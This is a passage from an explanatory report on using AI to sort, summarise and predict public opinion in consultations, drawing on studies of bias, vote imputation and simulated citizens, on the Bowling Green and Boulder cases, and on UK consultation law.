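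People can be wrong about whether their opinion is unusual, so the researchers also used software to find responses whose content differed from the rest. For example, one person linked tariffs to conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. The groups picked out by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%. Most models again represented the unusual opinions less well, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Group size doesn't explain this result, because the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002 when the researchers formed "minorities" of the same size at random.

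The study's weak point is its judge. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), though much better than those of general-purpose models. It may also give low scores to opinions that are vague or unlike those in its training data, even when a summary covers them. This is a real possibility because people who considered themselves a minority often sounded unsure.

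Some loss is reasonable. A two-page summary of 1,000 opinions about AI doesn't need to mention kombucha, and a report that gave every opinion equal space would exaggerate the rare ones. But rare comments matter more when the convener is looking for problems with a plan. For example, only one bus driver may know that buses on a diverted route won't fit under a bridge.

### Speaking order, party and language in parliamentary debates

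A summary can also attribute an opinion to someone who never expressed it. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) studied this problem in five language models' summaries of European Parliament debates. Common measures of summary quality compare the overall content of two texts, so a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support can still score well. The researchers instead extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with the original speech. This let them distinguish omitted points from invented ones.

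All five models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented people who spoke languages other than English less faithfully, and they produced better results for left-of-centre parties. The difference between parties came mainly from omissions, so a convener who only compares the sentences in a summary with the speeches will find inventions but won't see who is missing.

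Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't reduce the biases. The researchers also had each model summarise every speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combine these short summaries. This significantly reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle for all five models, although differences by party and language remained.

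*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order in its summaries of short opinions. Length may explain the contrast, since a parliamentary debate contains much more text for each speaker, but neither study tests this. Conveners can still easily guard against order effects by doing what the Department for Transport's tool does. It goes through the responses several times and shuffles them each time, so that no comment is always in the middle.

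### Statements written for a group to adopt

Some systems write a statement that a group might endorse, rather than summarising what its members said. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses the predictions to choose one. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

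In the experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but a popular statement can still leave out the main disagreement. Cyclists and shopkeepers might all endorse "Market Street should work for everyone who uses it", but the council couldn't learn from that whether to close the street to cars. The participants did read and rate the text themselves, whereas in an ordinary consultation people may not learn how officials summarised their views until the final report appears.

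### How to check the sorting and the summary

A convener should have two people label a random sample of responses without seeing the tool's labels or each other's, then compare the tool's labels with each person's. Judging by how much scores varied in the Pathways evaluation, a sample of 400 responses would give an F1 score with a margin of error of about 0.03 to 0.05. At a minute per response, the two reviewers would need a little over 13 hours in total, less than the experts spent checking the water responses. If another group reviewed the same sample with the tool's labels visible, the difference in results would measure anchoring. Neither the incubator's Pathways evaluation nor the Department for Transport's made this comparison on the same responses.

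The Department for Transport hoped that the model's confidence in each label would show which ones needed checking, but the model rated every label as almost certain, including those that reviewers considered wrong. The department now gives users a confidence interval for each theme's share of responses. The interval accounts for chance variation in who responded but not for labelling mistakes. With 25,600 responses, the average per question in the department's driving-test consultation, a theme with a 20% share would have a margin of about half a percentage point either way. If the tool had assigned that theme a quarter too often, the correct share would be 16%, well outside that margin.

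Small groups need their own scores, because the overall average can hide a complete failure on one of them. A random sample of 400 will contain only about four responses from a group that makes up 1% of respondents. The convener could label additional responses from small groups, such as wheelchair users or people who wrote in Welsh, and report recall separately for each group. It could do the same for each rare theme, using a keyword search to find comments the model may have missed. The search will miss comments that use unexpected words, so it would supplement the random sample rather than replace it.

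Each claim in a summary should link to the responses behind it. A reader who doubts that "many traders feared losing deliveries" could then open the comments and check whether traders wrote them. Consult's dashboard already lets officials read the original responses for each theme. Links help readers find invented or misread claims, but not omitted opinions. To find omissions, a reviewer has to take a random set of responses and check whether the summary includes each one's main point. Consult's software helped officials find the main themes in 800 responses about digital inclusion more quickly, but they still had to read every response to write the report.

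Respondents could also check how their comments were sorted and summarised. A council could email each participant the draft summary and the themes it had assigned to their comment, and ask whether anything important was missing or wrong. A shopkeeper whose comment about deliveries had been filed under "parking" would notice immediately, and wouldn't be anchored in the same way as an official, because they already know what they meant. Neither the Pathways nor the Department for Transport evaluation asked respondents to do this. The closest evidence comes from the 4,500 people who rated how well summaries represented their opinions, but those summaries were of other people's contributions.

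That experiment shows that many people can give such ratings, but not that their corrections would improve a report. Those who reply will again be a self-selected group, and some will complain that their argument deserved more space even though the summary describes it correctly. The council could ask a random subset, send reminders, and have an official compare each complaint with the original comment. It can't email people who responded anonymously, but the website could show them the assigned themes just after they submit, if the list of themes is ready by then.

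## What goes wrong when a model fills in opinions nobody gave?

Suppose the 4,000 participants in the Market Street consultation submit 600 statements and each vote on 30 of them. That is 5% of the votes they could cast, and the city's other 196,000 adults haven't voted at all. If a model could predict the missing votes, the council could estimate support for every statement, or find out what absent residents think, without taking up more of anyone's time.

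Conveners and researchers use prediction in three ways. They fill gaps in the votes of people who took part, as the commercial platform Remesh does. They predict what a known person would think of a policy that person hasn't considered. And they simulate people who were never asked, by having a language model answer as, say, a 60-year-old farmer. A model that fills gaps can draw on the votes a participant did cast, for example 30 of them, but a model that simulates the farmer has no such votes to draw on.

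### Filling gaps in a table of votes

Polis fills in missing votes with averages but counts only real votes when it reports agreement. Remesh, which has prominent users at the United Nations according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), includes predicted votes in its percentages. Remesh participants answer an open question, then vote on some of the other answers. A model predicts the missing votes from the wording of the answers and patterns in the existing votes, so someone who liked two answers about cheaper buses will probably get a predicted "agree" on a third.

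*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes using Remesh to write three sets of guidelines for AI assistants. Each set involved more than 1,500 people, around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 votes per answer. One results screen lists answers that 55% of 273 participants supposedly agree with, and breaks the figure down by age, sex and religion. If the 55% were based only on 20 random votes, its margin of error would be about 22 points. The model can reduce that error by using votes on similar answers, but the screen doesn't show how many people voted on an answer or how uncertain the percentage is. In 2024, Goldberg and colleagues listed calculating a margin of error for totals that include predicted votes as one of the problems still to solve.

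In this case the predictions affected only which ideas entered the draft guidelines. Another group of participants then voted on the finished text, and the reported support of 75–81% comes from those votes.

### Why an accurate model can get the total wrong

Suppose 200 of 1,000 residents support a plan, and a model predicts each resident's view with 75% accuracy. It gets 250 residents wrong, and the level of support it predicts depends on how many of those 250 are supporters.

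| How the 250 errors fall | Supporters counted as opponents | Opponents counted as supporters | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same rate on both sides (25%) | 50 | 200 | 35% |
| In equal numbers, so that they cancel | 125 | 125 | 20% |
| Only on opponents | 0 | 250 | 45% |
| On every supporter and 50 opponents | 200 | 50 | 5% |

When the errors cancel, the total is right, but the model has misclassified 125 of the 200 supporters, so the council would get a false picture of who the supporters are. A model that predicted opposition for everyone would be 80% accurate, yet its estimate of support would be zero.

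The same problem appears in real consultations. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues tested gap-filling methods on 14 sets of votes from Polis, Remesh and the platform Make.org (*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, 2026). They hid 15% of the votes to measure how accurately each method predicted them. They also checked whether each statement's approval rate stayed within the 95% margin of error of the votes people had cast after the model filled the gaps. No method passed this check for more than 95% of the statements in any consultation. Accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in how well the methods did on this check, and the most accurate method ranked fifth on it.

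Lequeu and colleagues also compared predicted with real approval within groups, such as age groups, and recorded the largest error for each statement. These errors averaged nearly 22 points even with the best method. Some of that is probably due to chance, because two of the three consultations used for this measure had only about six votes per statement.

The approval check treats the votes people cast as a random sample, but platforms such as Polis show some statements mainly to certain participants. If a model corrected for that uneven exposure, the check could count the correction as an error. The results therefore don't prove that filled-in totals are always worse than raw ones, though they do show that a high accuracy score is a poor reason to trust a total.

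### Predicting a view on a new policy

Gudiño-Rosero's October 2026 thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, explores whether a language model could act as a citizen's "digital twin" and express preferences on policies the citizen hasn't assessed. In the main experiment, first published in 2024, 267 Brazilian volunteers chose between pairs of proposals taken from the 2022 manifestos of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The four best models were right about 69–77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

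A fairer baseline is to assume that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservative voters always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's proposals and one from outside his manifesto, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. When both proposals came from the same manifesto, the rule can't make a prediction, but the models were right 65–77% of the time.

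So the models had learned something beyond party loyalty. But they were given only a short demographic profile of each person, so the experiment measured how well they could predict strangers' choices. A twin given its owner's earlier votes might do better, and so might newer models, since the ones tested were from the GPT-3.5 generation. All the models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for left-wing participants, and less accurate for people without a college education.

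Predictions also improved estimates of the whole group's preferences, mostly when the sample was very small. With real choices from only 5% of the volunteers (about 13 people), the sample's scores for the proposals explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding predicted choices for about 50 more people raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, predictions added only 7–10 percentage points. The full group here is the 267 volunteers, and a model trained on their choices can't show how Brazilians who didn't volunteer would have chosen.

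Gudiño-Rosero also built agents to represent Swiss lawmakers, using their speeches and votes from 2003 to 2023. Agents from the same party commented on drafts of a joint statement, which a language model revised over five rounds. The study tested whether the final statement represented more of the party's internal factions than its official press release did. The table shows how many legislative projects had a clear improvement.

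| Party | Rated by the lawmakers' agents | Rated using the lawmakers' later speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

The gains were uneven, and for the Liberals they depended heavily on the rating method. A language model produced the ratings in both columns, so nobody knows whether the lawmakers would feel better represented. On the press releases, the agents' ratings matched the speech-based ones fairly well for the Social Democrats (a correlation of 0.68) but poorly for the Swiss People's Party (0.22). Press releases are also an easy benchmark to beat, because parties write them partly to look united.

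### Simulating citizens and their discussions

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six recent language models could stand in for the South Korean public. The researchers had the models answer eight policy questions as 640 fictional people, balanced by sex, age, education and region, then compared the answers with two national surveys. Within demographic groups, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol differed from the survey results by an average of 29 percentage points.

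The simulated citizens were far too alike. All of them put flexible working for parents ahead of higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of people in the survey. On the original questionnaires, two simulated people from the same demographic group chose an identical pair of answers 46–47% of the time, while two real people did so only 4–8% of the time. The models also did poorly at showing which groups were more favourable to a policy. Across 110 comparisons between groups, GPT-6-sol matched the direction of the real difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. Detailed life stories didn't help either. The average gap was 31 points with them and 30 points with demographic facts alone.

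The researchers then put the agents in groups of six for three rounds of discussion. The transcripts looked like good deliberation, with reasons on both sides and replies to earlier points, and 35–50% of the agents changed position. But when each agent could see only its own earlier contributions, the groups still reached nearly the same final positions for five of the six models. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore didn't depend on what the other agents wrote. A one-line reminder of an agent's starting position made changes much rarer.

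A harder test compared AI agents with a real South Korean citizens' panel, which in 2017 considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues created 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. Among those who took a side, 57% of the real panel initially wanted to resume construction, compared with 29–89% of the agents, depending on the model. After three days of discussion, the panel's figure was 59%. After the simulated discussions, all six models produced a majority for halting construction, so a government that relied on them would have received the opposite advice.

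The simulated discussion was much more limited than the real one, which included expert presentations and question sessions. But this difference can't explain the wrong starting opinions. Ignorance of the case can't explain them either, since all six models gave the panel's actual recommendation when the researchers asked for it directly.

### Is it legitimate to count a predicted opinion?

Supporters of prediction can point out that real votes are unequal too. Someone who votes on 300 statements affects ten times as many totals as someone who votes on 30, and Goldberg and colleagues note that this can bias the results. People who work shifts or care for relatives also miss votes. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) discusses methods that treat their missed votes as missing data that a model can estimate.

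Some people don't vote because they have no opinion, distrust the convener or think the question is badly framed. The methods in the test by Lequeu and colleagues could predict only agreement or disagreement, so they would assign an opinion to all of these people. People who take part can also change their minds after reading an opponent's argument, or propose something that isn't on the list. They have no chance to do either if a model predicts their opinions from their past views instead.

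Goldberg and colleagues warn that synthetic participation could weaken a process's legitimacy and dilute the public's agency. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) points out that institutions may be tempted to use simulations because real participation would be slower, more expensive or more resistant. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) adds that officials often lack the technical knowledge to question a simulation, so it replaces their judgement instead of informing it. The paper argues that affected communities should help choose the scenarios, assumptions and outcomes before anyone builds the model.

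How serious these objections are depends on how the convener uses the predictions. Using them to choose the next statement on someone's screen takes little away from that person, who still decides how to vote. Adding them to a published total is much harder to defend. The argument that predictions include absent people is also weaker than it sounds, because the models may be least accurate for those people. In Brazil, they were less accurate for people without a college education.

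### How to use predictions without misleading anyone

A council can often do without predictions. The 4,000 Market Street participants cast 120,000 votes. If the software spread these randomly across the 600 statements, each would receive about 200 votes, enough to estimate its support among participants to within about 7 percentage points. Predictions are more useful when the council wants to know how small groups differ, because a group with a tenth of the participants would cast only about 20 votes on each statement.

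A convener that publishes predictions should keep them separate from real votes. "Of the 200 people who voted, 112 agreed; a model estimates that 48% of all participants agree" gives readers much more information than "48% agree".

The convener should also hide some real votes from the model and use them to measure its error rates for supporters and opponents separately. In the example with 20% support, this test could show that the model misclassified a quarter of each group. If the true share of supporters is s, the predicted share is 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s). Setting this equal to the model's 35% gives s = 20%, so the convener could correct the total. The correction works only if the model has the same error rates for people who didn't vote on a statement. To make that more likely, the software could choose a few statements at random for each participant and use their votes on those statements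 for the test.

As with theme mapping, the convener should report accuracy separately for each group. With 100 hidden votes from a group, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Analysts can also repeat their work on a dataset with no missing votes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) did this with votes from British discussion groups to check that its findings didn't depend on Remesh's predictions. The website could also let participants see and correct the votes predicted for them.

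A council should use simulated citizens only in rehearsals, where they could help it find confusing questions, test its software or give new facilitators practice. They may also suggest arguments the organisers have overlooked. The agents in the Korean study produced varied reasons on both sides, although Jang and colleagues had no data to test whether real citizens would give the same ones. If simulated citizens raised ambulance access in a rehearsal for Market Street, the council could add it as a seed statement and let residents vote on it.

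## How do officials and the press misread results that are correctly computed?

Officials and journalists can also misdescribe a result when all the votes are real and the software has processed them correctly. The 2025 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, offers several examples. The organisers and the press publicised it widely, and there is no sign that anyone miscounted the votes.

### Participants become "residents"

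About 7,900 people chose to take part in a Kentucky town's AI-assisted deliberation, and on 2,370 of the 3,940 ideas, at least 80% of those who voted agreed. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* instead reported that at least 80% of respondents agreed on 2,370 ideas, and that the town "discovered its residents agree on almost everything". That would require more than 6,300 supporters for each of those ideas, but the ideas received an average of 263 votes each, so on average only about one participant in 30 voted on each idea. Apolitical correctly explains that the 80% refers to the people who voted on each idea.

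The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Coastal elites talk AI. Middle America puts it to work* made a similar mistake. It was written by Doug Gorman, the elected head of the county government, and Yasmin Green, who runs Jigsaw, the Google unit whose software sorted the ideas. They wrote that one in ten residents had joined in and that the town's plans would now reflect "what residents truly want". Across the whole county of 143,000 people, turnout was closer to one in 18. Even with a much higher turnout, the views of people who chose to take part could not show what everyone else wants.

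### Agreement becomes a discovery

Gorman and Green also call it surprising that over half the ideas had "near-universal support". That phrase is too strong for an idea that one voter in five may not have supported. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because agreement is normal on Polis. In the 119 conversations that Gelauff studied, 21,432 statements received at least ten votes from people other than their author. Of these, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. The share is similar if the minimum is one vote (80.2%) or 50 (83.6%).

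Participants mostly write proposals they hope others will like, and people can agree that a town needs more restaurants without giving anything up. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Moderation may raise agreement a little, since statements that conveners rejected had drawn 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements in the same conversation.

Bowling Green may still have been more united than other places. Its organisers counted ideas with at least 80% agreement, which is a harder test than a simple majority, and Gelauff doesn't report how many statements usually pass it. Someone could find out by counting them in other conversations with public data. Until then, it is accurate to say that most ideas won majority support, as they usually do on Polis. It would be more useful to report which ideas did much better or worse than the rest.

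### Opinion groups become camps

A report that leads with the number of opinion groups can also mislead readers, because Polis always reports at least two groups and the number is unstable. In the Market Street consultation, such a report could lead an official or journalist to write, "The street closure has split the city into two camps".

Even a stable grouping describes only patterns in the votes. The participants didn't join these groups and may not know they exist. An official who names one of them "the drivers" has added an interpretation, because the software has no data on who owns a car. The size of each group also depends on who took part, so a group with two-thirds of the participants may represent a minority of the city's residents.

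It would be better to write, "The software sorted participants into two groups, which disagreed most about deliveries, although 80% of each group wanted more benches." This wording shows the council what the disagreement is about and makes no claim about the city. Without the detail about deliveries and benches, a journalist could use the same conversation to describe the city as divided or united.

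### Mentions become support

Software that sorts written ideas by topic counts the ideas in each one, and readers can mistake those counts for a ranking of what people want. In Bowling Green, Polygraph lists 330 ideas about entertainment venues and activities and 17 about specialised healthcare. Yet better local access to specialist doctors, so that people needn't drive to Nashville, was among the ideas with the widest agreement.

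On a voting platform, only one person needs to write a good idea, because everyone else can vote for it. There are also many more ways to propose a new venue than to ask for a heart specialist. The number of ideas counted under a topic also depends on how finely the software divides the topics. Bowling Green's healthcare ideas fell into nine subtopics, whose counts add up to 153. The report could accurately say that participants suggested many different entertainment venues, and that those who voted on specialist healthcare strongly supported it.

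A count of how often people mention a topic may not show whether they are for or against it. In spring 2026, Boulder, Colorado, asked residents about city spending. The City of Boulder's *Fund Our Future* (2026) reports that tax and revenue was the most common topic in the written comments, but some people wanted new taxes and others thought the city already collected enough. Either side could accurately say that "tax was the top concern" and use it to support their position.

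The number of times an argument is mentioned also doesn't measure its strength. One firefighter's warning that a fire engine can't get past the new bollards may matter more than 50 complaints about parking.

### A quick vote becomes deliberation

Apolitical describes Polis as a platform for "large-scale online deliberation". Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, uses Bowling Green as one of three case studies and concludes that Americans are willing to take part in well-designed "deliberative processes". This wording suggests that participants weighed opposing arguments before reaching a conclusion.

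The typical Polis participant casts 28 votes in about four minutes, or one every eight or nine seconds, and only about 8.5% of participants can be shown to return for a second session. People do seem to think a little about what they read, since Gelauff found that they take about 10% longer over a statement when they disagree with the majority. Bowling Green's participants cast an unusually high average of 131 votes each, but like other Polis participants, they couldn't reply to one another.

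If anyone deliberated in Bowling Green, it was probably the volunteers, around 100 community leaders who met monthly in eight groups and later reviewed the public's ideas together. Austria combined deliberation and online voting more openly in 2022, when a national climate assembly met over six weekends and more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that fed into it. Officials and reporters describing the online part of such a process can accurately write that "participants voted on one another's ideas", but not that "after deliberation, residents concluded" something.

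### What the headline leaves out

Readers also can't interpret percentages properly without knowing who wrote the statements. Conveners in Gelauff's collection prepared a median of 23 seed statements per conversation before voting opened. By the end, seed statements made up 17.6% of all statements in the median conversation and 77% in one conversation.

Among statements with at least seven votes from others, 70.1% of the opening seeds written by conveners won majority agreement, compared with 84.2% of the statements participants wrote. Disagreements made up 29.4% of the votes on opening seeds and 17.0% of those on participants' statements. Gelauff can't tell why, but conveners may include controversial positions on purpose, or participants may prefer to write things that others will like.

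The convener therefore probably influences the results more by choosing the topics than by inflating approval. If all 20 of the council's seeds are about how to close Market Street, the results will show the most popular way to close it, even if many participants would rather leave it open. Those participants can propose leaving it open, but the convener decides whether others will see the proposal. In the median open-ended conversation, conveners rejected 30% of participants' statements, and the data don't include the reasons.

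Costs are another common omission. Bowling Green's participants could support a museum, a railway and lower taxes without choosing between them. In Boulder, each person had 100 dots to divide among 25 services, so more money for one service meant less for another. Four dots meant keeping a service at its current level, and only eight services averaged more than that. If the city had asked people whether they agreed with spending more on each service separately, many more services would probably have won majority support.

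But a fixed budget has its own bias. Several online respondents deliberately left dots unused because they thought the city should spend less. The city left all 82 surveys with fewer than 100 dots out of its rankings, so these respondents had no effect on the rankings. The city disclosed the exclusion and kept their written comments.

Readers also need to know what was in the news. A summary of Austin's June 2020 budget exercise would mislead anyone who didn't know that a police officer had killed George Floyd days earlier. In Boulder's exercise, which ran from 31 March to 19 April, maintenance of public buildings ranked first overall. The City of Boulder notes that this fits a documented $400 million maintenance backlog, but staff presented that backlog to the city council on 9 April, and publicity about it may have influenced some answers. Comparing the surveys from before and after that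 date would help show whether it did.

### How summaries become too confident

Calibration is the match between how confidently people make claims and how often those claims are right. If an official calls ten findings "almost certain" and only six hold up, the official is overconfident. Shortening a text can unintentionally introduce overconfidence. For example, "Of the 1,100 people who voted on the statement, 62% agreed" becomes "participants agreed", then "residents want".

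Language models often make the same change. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. A conclusion counted as broad if it left out a quantity ("patients" instead of "many patients"), put a past result in the present tense, or presented a finding as a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of the summaries did. When the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80.

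The researchers also compared the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and a setting that makes output less random reduced the odds by 76%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently. Some of the changes are harmless, since a present-tense sentence can be justified. But consultation reports depend heavily on the kind of qualifier that the models dropped, such as "of those who voted".

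Which text the model reads also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals, but giving a model the full report instead of the press release takes little effort, so journalists who want a summary should do so. Using a second model to check the first may not help much. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models consistently gave sweeping scientific claims higher ratings than laypeople did.

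Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test whether readers believed the overstated summaries. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of trust in research summaries, warns that readers could accept them as faithful. There is little direct evidence on this from consultations, but people in Bowling Green were confident in the results. In surveys afterwards, 96% of local leaders said the report made it easier to represent their community, and 83% of participants expected a better plan, according to Apolitical. Without demographic data, those leaders couldn't know how well the participants represented the community. The report's producers did advise readers to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions.

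### Choosing the findings that suit

When a consultation produces hundreds of popular ideas, officials can choose which ones to talk about. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that it was gratifying to see consensus on larger ideas such as redeveloping the riverfront, which received over 80% positive feedback. Gorman later called the riverfront a clear priority, and the county asked the federal government for funding on that basis.

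An 80% score alone can't make the riverfront a priority, because 2,370 ideas, 60% of the total, scored that high. With so many to choose from, a planning group could find public support for almost any programme it already favoured. Nothing shows that Gorman had already decided to redevelop the riverfront, and it may well be popular. Warren County's 2026 plan names nine priority initiatives, one of which combines riverfront development with a larger convention centre, a hotel and an indoor sports complex. The plan's summary of these initiatives gives no vote figures.

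This kind of selection, often called motivated reading, can happen without dishonesty. People notice results that confirm what they believe and look harder for faults in the others. A councillor who supports the closure may quote the 60% of participants who favoured it, while an opponent points out that half of them came from the centre. One test is to ask officials what result would have made them drop their plan. If they can't name one, the consultation probably had little influence on the decision.

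### How much authority should a result have?

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that all these outputs should guide public debate but never settle it. They reason that there is no finished "collective will" to measure, because what people say they want depends on the options they see and on whether they answer in public or in private. Even when everyone's preferences are fixed, the result depends on the counting method.

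An example from their paper, applied to Market Street, shows how. Seven residents rank full closure, closure at weekends and no closure.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full closure | Weekends only | No closure |
| 2 | Weekends only | No closure | Full closure |
| 1 | No closure | Weekends only | Full closure |

If only first choices count, full closure wins with four of the seven. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, weekend closure wins by nine points to eight. Both methods are reasonable, so the claim that "the residents want full closure" is incomplete unless it includes the counting method.

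Revel and Pénigaud therefore compare such results to a compass, which helps people find a direction, rather than to a surveyor's fixed marker. They still think some pictures of public opinion are better than others. A reasonable one responds to real changes in what people think, but it is still an interpretation and may be wrong.

Election results are binding even though they, too, depend on the counting method. Revel and Pénigaud argue that elections differ because everyone can understand how a vote counts, whereas few people can follow how a language model turned thousands of comments into a paragraph. Citizens can't give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand, and they can't hold a model responsible for a bad decision. If they deferred to it because it seemed cleverer, they would also be giving up on governing themselves.

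This is a good argument against binding results, but if a result is only a guide, officials can follow it when they like it and ignore it when they don't. Revel and Pénigaud themselves warn that leaders may use such tools to justify their platforms after the fact. A council can reduce this danger by committing in advance to explain its response, even if it doesn't commit to following the result.

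### Reporting results so that they are harder to misread

A convener can prevent many of these errors by attaching the same short form to every published percentage. For the statement that the press office misread in the Market Street consultation, the form might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who took part | Volunteers; half came from the centre, where a tenth of the city's adults live |
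| How many | 4,000 of 200,000 adults took part, and 1,100 voted on this statement |
| Exact wording and author | "Market Street should be safer for children", written by the council |
| Result | 1,001 agreed (91%); 99 disagreed or passed |
| Uncertainty | No margin of error for the city, because participants chose themselves |
| What it leaves out | The statement doesn't mention cars, costs or closing the street |

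The last row would have prevented the claim that nine in ten participants backed the closure. The form should also list the dates of the vote and any major news from that period.

Before the consultation opens, the council should announce how it will use the results. It could promise to hold a trial before any permanent closure if fewer than half of a random sample support closing the street, and to answer any safety objection that the fire service confirms, however few people raise it. The rule has to suit the method, since a promise to adopt every idea with 80% agreement would have committed Bowling Green to 2,370 projects. If circumstances change, the council may need to depart from its rule, but it would then have to explain why in public.

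Someone with no stake in the decision should read the results separately and write down the main findings before seeing the convener's version. Differences between the two versions would show where the convener made a choice. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that interpreting one online dialogue thoroughly takes dozens of hours and some knowledge of statistics. A small council could limit the second reading to the findings it plans to quote. Bowling Green's organisers made a second reading possible by publishing the full data set. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, adds that people should be able to trace a summary of their views back to the evidence and contest it.

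Conveners should also report disagreement alongside agreement. Affordable housing came 14th in Boulder's overall ranking, which mostly reflected homeowners who had answered online. Someone who saw only that ranking might conclude that residents cared little about affordable housing. The City of Boulder also published separate results for its two groups of respondents, and affordable housing came first among people who had attended community conversations and among renters who had answered online.

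Boulder's report is unusually careful in comparing respondents with the city's population and stating that the exercise was not a valid poll. But it still calls the overall figures "a reasonable read of broad sentiment" where the two groups agree. Homeowners made up 60% of one group and 69% of the other, but 47% of households citywide, so the groups could agree with each other and still differ from the city.

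### Rewriting a headline

Gizmodo's subheading credits a Kentucky town with using AI to strip away political labels and discovering that its residents agree on almost everything. A more accurate version would be:

**People in a Kentucky online consultation backed most of the ideas they voted on**

*About 7,900 people chose to take part. On 60% of the ideas, at least 80% of those who voted agreed. The organisers kept no data on who the participants were.*

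The revised headline replaces "residents" with "people in an online consultation" and "almost everything" with a figure that readers can check. It omits the AI because the AI only sorted and summarised the ideas after voting closed. Because the website was anonymous, participants didn't see political labels, and nobody recorded whether Democrats and Republicans both took part. The article's claim of agreement "beyond party lines" therefore has no support.

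The new headline is duller, but a journalist could make it more interesting by choosing a single idea, such as "Kentucky consultation: participants want specialist doctors closer than Nashville". That would also be more useful to a county planner, who can act on that request.

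## What should public bodies be required to do about each kind of failure?

A public body that uses software to interpret public opinion should have to plan the following checks before it invites anyone to take part.

| Failure | Check | Who | When | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants differ from the population | Compare them with the census and with a random sample | Survey statistician | While the exercise is open | Publish with a warning, or repeat with random invitations |
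| Fake or duplicate entries | Examine timing and duplicates, and contact some of the named senders | Data team, with an outside auditor | Before analysis | Discard proven fakes and publish results with and without doubtful entries |
| Unstable opinion groups or faulty routing | Regroup the votes with other settings and inspect the routing log | Independent analyst | After voting closes | Correct the groups; repeat the vote, or add a warning, if routing hid statements |
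| Comments sorted wrongly or left out of a summary | Label a random sample blind, with extra responses from small groups | Two people who haven't seen the output | Before anyone writes the report | Correct the labels and recount |
| Inaccurate predicted opinions | Hide some real votes and measure the errors by group | Independent analyst | Before publishing totals | Discard the predictions and report real votes only |
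| A correct result described too strongly | Compare each claim with the question, the votes and the participants | Editor with no stake in the decision | Before publication | Correct the text, publicly if it is already out |

How a public body should respond to a failure depends on whether the information still exists. It can sort a comment again, but it can't recover votes that people never cast. "Discard" should also mean moving entries to a separate file, because an official who deletes a library user's response by mistake can't restore it.

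The convener should decide in advance what counts as a failed check. Suppose the Market Street council promises to sort its comments again if the tool misses more than a fifth of the mentions of any major theme. In a blind sample of 400 comments, about 48 would concern deliveries. If the tool missed 20 of those, the council would have to re-sort the comments, and an officer with a deadline couldn't decide that finding 58% was good enough. Someone also needs the power to hold back the report. In an English council this could be the monitoring officer, who already has to warn councillors about unlawful decisions.

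### What UK law requires

A public body in Britain has no general duty to consult. It must consult if a statute requires it, or if it has created what lawyers call a legitimate expectation, for example by promising to. Once it consults, it must follow the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case against the London borough of Brent. It must consult while its plans can still change, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account.

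The Supreme Court confirmed these principles in 2014, according to the Consultation Institute, a British organisation that advises on consultations. In that case, Haringey council had asked residents about cutting council tax support without mentioning other ways to cover the shortfall, and the court ruled the consultation unfair. A council might have a similar problem if its seed statements cover only how to close Market Street, not whether to close it.

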